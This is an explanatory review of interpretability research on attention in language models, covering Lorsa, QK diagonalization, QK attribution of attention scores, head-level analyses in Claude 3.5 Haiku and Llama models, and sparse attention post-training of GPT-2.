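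He and colleagues acknowledge that it is doubtful whether the heads can be understood independently, because they share QK circuits. They also report that most Lorsa heads are inactive, that the method can't find attention units spread over several layers, and that early attempts to find Lorsa heads that shape later heads' attention patterns failed. In a two-layer model, however, they traced an induction circuit by replacing both the attention and the MLP layers and looking for the feature pairs that contributed most to the attention scores.

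Another experiment suggests that Lorsa's own QK circuits add fairly little accuracy. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when its query and key matrices started from random values, and 12.4% when it kept the original model's matrices. The authors conclude that Lorsa learns something the original matrices lack, but the difference is about one percentage point, so most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on new rules for where to attend. Where the new rules differ from the original model's, an explanation of why a Lorsa head attends somewhere may not be true of the original model.

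OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which replace both the attention and the MLP layers with sparse stand-ins. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, could use these replacements to generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each Lorsa layer for that model has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token, according to Neuronpedia.

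In these graphs, attention steps have their own nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting one shows the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both singly and in pairs. The original attribution graphs lacked this kind of information. But the method only lists the largest contributions to a score, which is possible with a QK circuit of any rank, so it doesn't require the simple QK units that both groups had wanted.

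### How much rank does a QK circuit need?

Both groups tried to build attention from low-rank QK circuits, and neither got good reconstructions. They used different models, training targets and architectures, so a mistake in one group's code is unlikely to explain both results. However, Lorsa had two difficulties with low rank that don't apply to QK diagonalization.

One difficulty comes from softmax. Kamath and colleagues later broke down attention scores on a prompt that begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two interactions raised the attention score for "Sue", one because it followed "Mary" and the other because it was part of an aunt's name. The two were independent, so the table of interactions has a rank of at least 2.

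As an invented example, suppose each interaction adds 3 to a position's score. One position satisfies both conditions, two satisfy a different one each, and a fourth satisfies neither. A head that adds the scores before softmax gives the first position 91% of its attention. Two rank-1 heads that each check one condition give it only 48% each, because each head gives equal attention to the position that satisfies only its condition. Lorsa heads have separate softmaxes, so reducing them to rank 1 prevents them from combining conditions in this way. QK diagonalization can still combine them because it adds up its features before softmax. The Aunt Mary Sue example fits that design, since Kamath and colleagues saw no strong interactions across the two pairs, although they warn that the full picture has many more terms.

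Lorsa's other difficulty follows from its rank-1 OV circuits. One Pythia head performs induction only for the word "you". Its key side matches "you" after some word X, and its query side matches when the current word is X, where X may be "with", "thank", "do" or one of several other words. Because Lorsa splits induction by the copied word, each head has many contexts to match, and He and colleagues suggest that such heads may need several QK dimensions. If the QK and OV circuits were both rank-1, every combination of context and copied word would need its own head, which is the $NM$ in the replacement layer's penalty.

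Lorsa's result is therefore weak support for the view that rank-1 QK features are the wrong building blocks. Most of the evidence for that view comes from QK diagonalization, which may still have a training problem. In both methods, a large share of units do nothing. In August 2025, OpenMOSS attributed inactive features in dictionaries trained on attention outputs mainly to the low-rank structure of those outputs, and proposed a different initialization to fix the problem, according to the project page for its *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024). It is unknown whether a similar change would activate the unused QK features.

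Luger and colleagues also suspect that sums of heads with rank 1 in both circuits can't approximate every real head well. They leave open how much more rank is needed. Most attentional features might fit within ranks 2 to 6, which researchers have some experience interpreting, or some might need nearly the full head dimension. Lorsa's losses below the full dimension are weak evidence against the lower range, though the same two difficulties apply.

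*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) is more encouraging. It identifies low-rank, interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact, including parts for semantic categories and for binding, which keeps track of what belongs with what. So some of what determines attention is simple enough to interpret, but finding these parts is easier than rebuilding a head's whole attention pattern from them, which is what QK diagonalization tried to do.

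## Did breaking attention scores into feature pairs close the gap?

In July 2025, Anthropic's team returned to the idea of attributing each attention score to pairs of features, which it had put off in its March paper. Kamath and colleagues take a score that a head of the original model computed on one prompt and split it into parts that a person can understand. They don't train a replacement for the attention layer or try to simplify its QK circuits.

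### Splitting a score

The method, QK attribution, starts from SAE features of the residual stream. At the query position $q$ and the key position $k$, the stream is a sum of active features, a constant bias $b$ and an error $e$ that the features fail to rebuild:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + e_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature activations, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions. The score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, so multiplying out gives

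$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; \sum_i a_i v_i^\top W_{QK}(b+e_k) \;+\; \sum_j a'_j (b+e_q)^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; (b+e_q)^\top W_{QK}(b+e_k)$$

The first sum holds the feature pairs, and the other terms involve a bias or an error. Together they equal the score exactly. (Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on the tokens' positions, so there the method needs an adjustment.)

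As an invented example, take the question about the end of World War II. Two features are active at the end of the prompt, "needs an answer letter" with activation 2 and "open parenthesis" with activation 1. On the option 1945, "correct answer" has activation 1.5 and "year" has activation 2. Suppose $v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$ is 1.0 and 0.9 for the first query feature, and −0.2 and 0.1 for the second. Multiplying by the activations gives four contributions:

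| Query feature | "correct answer" | "year" |
|---|---|---|
| "needs an answer letter" | 2 × 1.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 |
| "open parenthesis" | 1 × (−0.2) × 1.5 = −0.3 | 1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Leaving out bias and error, the score is 6.5.

Real positions have many more active features. With 100 on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs, plus 404 terms that involve a bias or an error. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and start with the largest, an approach they call "somewhat brute force". It works best when a few terms stand out. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other pair active at the two positions. But Kamath and colleagues found that many independent pairs usually contribute.

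### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. The original attribution graphs don't show this, because each edge combines all the routes between two features. At each layer, a route can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options, so there are 169 possible routes across two layers and about 4.8 million across six. These counts don't include the different intermediate positions a route can pass through.

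Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so that no route passes through more than one head. For an edge from source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ to target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

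This is the head loading of the edge. It depends on both how strongly the head attends to the source and how well its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. A head that gives the source 80% of its attention but has a factor of 0.1 in the brackets contributes less than a head that gives it 20% and has a factor of 1. The researcher picks the heads with the highest loadings, then looks up the QK attributions for those heads at those positions.

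MTCs or attention output SAEs would also have limited each route to one head, but the team preferred SAEs on the residual stream because of the accumulating errors described earlier. With these SAEs, however, attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear. Transcoder features connect across an MLP layer through fixed weights, whereas an SAE-based graph has to use the layer's gradient at the activations of a single prompt. The resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt.

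### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the method recovers both steps of induction. At "Sally", a group of heads attends back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature on the query side matches a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. These heads carry over the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a small set of other heads attends to "Sally" because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle, and they bring "Sally" forward to the output.

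To test the second step, the team removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the chosen heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is a better test of attention than the March interventions, which held the attention patterns fixed. The team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and suspects this is because later heads compensate when one head stops attending. When the team froze the patterns of all the other heads, it needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

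The model answers the multiple-choice question largely as the team had guessed in March. A small group of heads attends to tokens with "correct answer" features. The query-side bias makes these heads always do this somewhat, and features for needing a multiple-choice answer strengthen the tendency. The team suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also added them to A or C. Kamath and colleagues report that the model's answer changed in ways that validated the mechanism.

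But this leaves open how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war, together with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues could not follow the mechanism further. Their explanation of why the heads select option B therefore relies on a feature that already marks it as correct.

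In November 2025, Anthropic's team tested the mechanism beyond that single question, using 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, but the heads no longer reliably attended to that option. QK attributions suggested a competing interaction, in which a refusal feature on the query side and harmful-phrase features on the key side together lowered the attention score. Suppressing the refusal feature only on the query side of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%.

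This is the method's strongest result so far, because it explains a failure across a whole set of questions and largely reverses it with a narrow intervention. But the explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, and the team had not worked out how error terms interact with the refusal feature.

A LessWrong post from outside Anthropic, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, also objects that a model can answer even when the options come before the question. The model can't mark an option as correct while processing the options, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In this and two smaller tests on other Llama models, nearly the same heads contributed most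 to the answer in both formats.

So "correct answer" features can't be the only mechanism, at least in those models. The post's evidence is weaker against the claim that a model uses these features when the question comes first, as it did in Anthropic's tests. The post's author concedes that the same heads could be part of two circuits. Comparing QK attributions for the two formats would be a natural way to test this.

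### Heads that check for agreement

In the previous examples, the features showed what the model was selecting. When Haiku has to say whether a banana is yellow, knowing which heads carry the edge is more informative than knowing the features. The team had expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the stated color, but found no clear evidence of this. The graphs for "yellow" and "red" both had strong inputs from "banana" and from generic noun features, with no obvious reason why one led to "Yes" and the other to "No".

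The head loadings showed that one set of heads, which "Progress on Attention" calls concordance heads, carries the edge for "yellow", while a set of discordance heads carries the edge for "red". The pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and the pair of "banana" and "red" features does the opposite. Adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". These heads also seem to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, again without clear evidence that the model calculates the sum first.

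### Competition and position

QK attribution explains scores, but a head's output depends on its attention pattern, where each position's share also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the invented example above, the "year" feature contributed the largest single term. If the other two options are also years and have the same "year" activation, the feature adds 3.8 to all three scores. The scores are then 6.5, 3.8 and 3.8, and softmax gives 1945 about 88% of the attention. Without the feature, the scores would be 2.7, 0 and 0, and 1945 would still get about 88%, so the largest term has no effect on which option the head attends to.

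Kamath and colleagues can compute both positive and negative attributions at every position, but they have to inspect them manually to find the important competitors. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still said they could not see logic that depends on competition between keys, because they had studied one pair of positions at a time. For example, a head could attend to A if it is present and to B otherwise, just by scoring A higher.

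*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that takes softmax into account. It splits each earlier component's output along the directions that a head's QK circuit reads, and ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax. Then it removes the top signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Signals that raise every score equally count as having no effect. On the task of choosing between two names, the average circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B had 87 components, down from 688 with an earlier version that used a linear approximation. Some of the reduction comes from a more precise choice of candidate signals, so it is unclear how much comes from accounting for softmax. In an automated test, short descriptions fit 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma.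 ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so it would not by itself explain where "correct answer" features come from.

The July analysis also left out position. If a text mentions several titles, "Sally" should attend to the most recent one, but "first name" matches "title preceding name" equally well for all of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* isolates part of the effect of position by splitting queries and keys into an average and a token-specific part. The score from the two averages shows whether a head attends mostly to the last few tokens or evenly across the whole sequence, and the other terms show which tokens and pairs of tokens get additional attention.

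### The same heads on ordinary text

Kamath and colleagues named each head for what it did on the prompt they were studying, and warned that the heads probably do other things elsewhere. Luger and colleagues followed up with HeadVis, which shows a head's behavior across a large body of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

"Progress on Attention" re-examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers. None of the examples on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. On other texts, such as a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, its key side responded to features that mark some content as relevant, and its query side responded to features indicating that the model is about to produce that content. The OV circuit then copied the information stored at the marked position. "Correct answer" is one of many such marking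 features. They point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together.

"Selects the correct answer" was therefore a fair description of what the head did on one prompt, but too narrow to cover its behavior in general. A role this broad might also help explain the Llama results, since one head could use different marks depending on whether the question or the options come first. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test against the rest.

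A second head shows that attributions can also miss a limit on what a head does. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. This is one of the three unrelated jobs described earlier for this head. On individual examples, QK attributions pair a feature for the three-digit ending with a feature for "1", which suggests a rule that covers all these years. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

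Attributions did better on a head that links places that don't belong together. To test for this pattern, the researchers constructed 185 sentences that each listed five cities as part of one country, though one city was foreign. The country's name attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. They then returned to an example from ordinary text, a passage about Zambia in which the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", for no reason apparent from the tokens. The top feature pair joined an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" to a Zambian feature at "a", and the researchers found that an earlier head had put Zambian features at "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Even so, many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit this pattern, and some aren't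 about places.

Luger and colleagues list four obstacles to breaking an attention layer into interpretable units, as transcoders do for MLP layers:

1. Researchers don't yet know what attentional features generally look like.
2. A single head can do several unrelated jobs.
3. Some features may span several heads.
4. Even the right unit may have a high rank, and the field has little experience in interpreting such objects.

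The answer-selection head may be an example of the fourth. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* gives measurements for another case, heads that recall which box holds which object. The part of the query-key space that tracks the order of the boxes usually has rank 2 or 3. The part that tracks the objects' identities usually has rank 9 or 10, above the range of 2 to 6 in which Luger and colleagues think features would be tractable. Together the two parts control most of the attention in these heads, but they leave some of the score unexplained. The method can also find only features that a researcher has thought to look for.

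### Training a model to attend less

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2 with a gate on every connection between two positions in each head. Each gate can close its connection completely, and training closes as many as it can while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original level. The resulting model used 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

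The researchers then trained CLTs on the original and the sparse model and measured how many query-key pairs and heads carry the edges in ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. These are pairs of positions within a head, so the 16.1 figure doesn't measure how many feature pairs make up a score. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

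With so few connections left, Draye and colleagues could trace what shaped the queries and keys of those five heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys, while features for bracketed tokens had the most effect on the queries. Kamath and colleagues had found a related mechanism in Haiku for the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is", but there the "opposite" features acted on the queries. Suppressing those features made Haiku offer synonyms of "small".

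A circuit found in the sparse model explains that model, but the original may solve the same task differently. Draye and colleagues also applied the training to a 7-billion-parameter model, which left 0.44% of its connections active, but training CLTs for it was too expensive. Their evidence for simpler attribution graphs therefore comes only from GPT-2, which they trained on sequences of 64 tokens.
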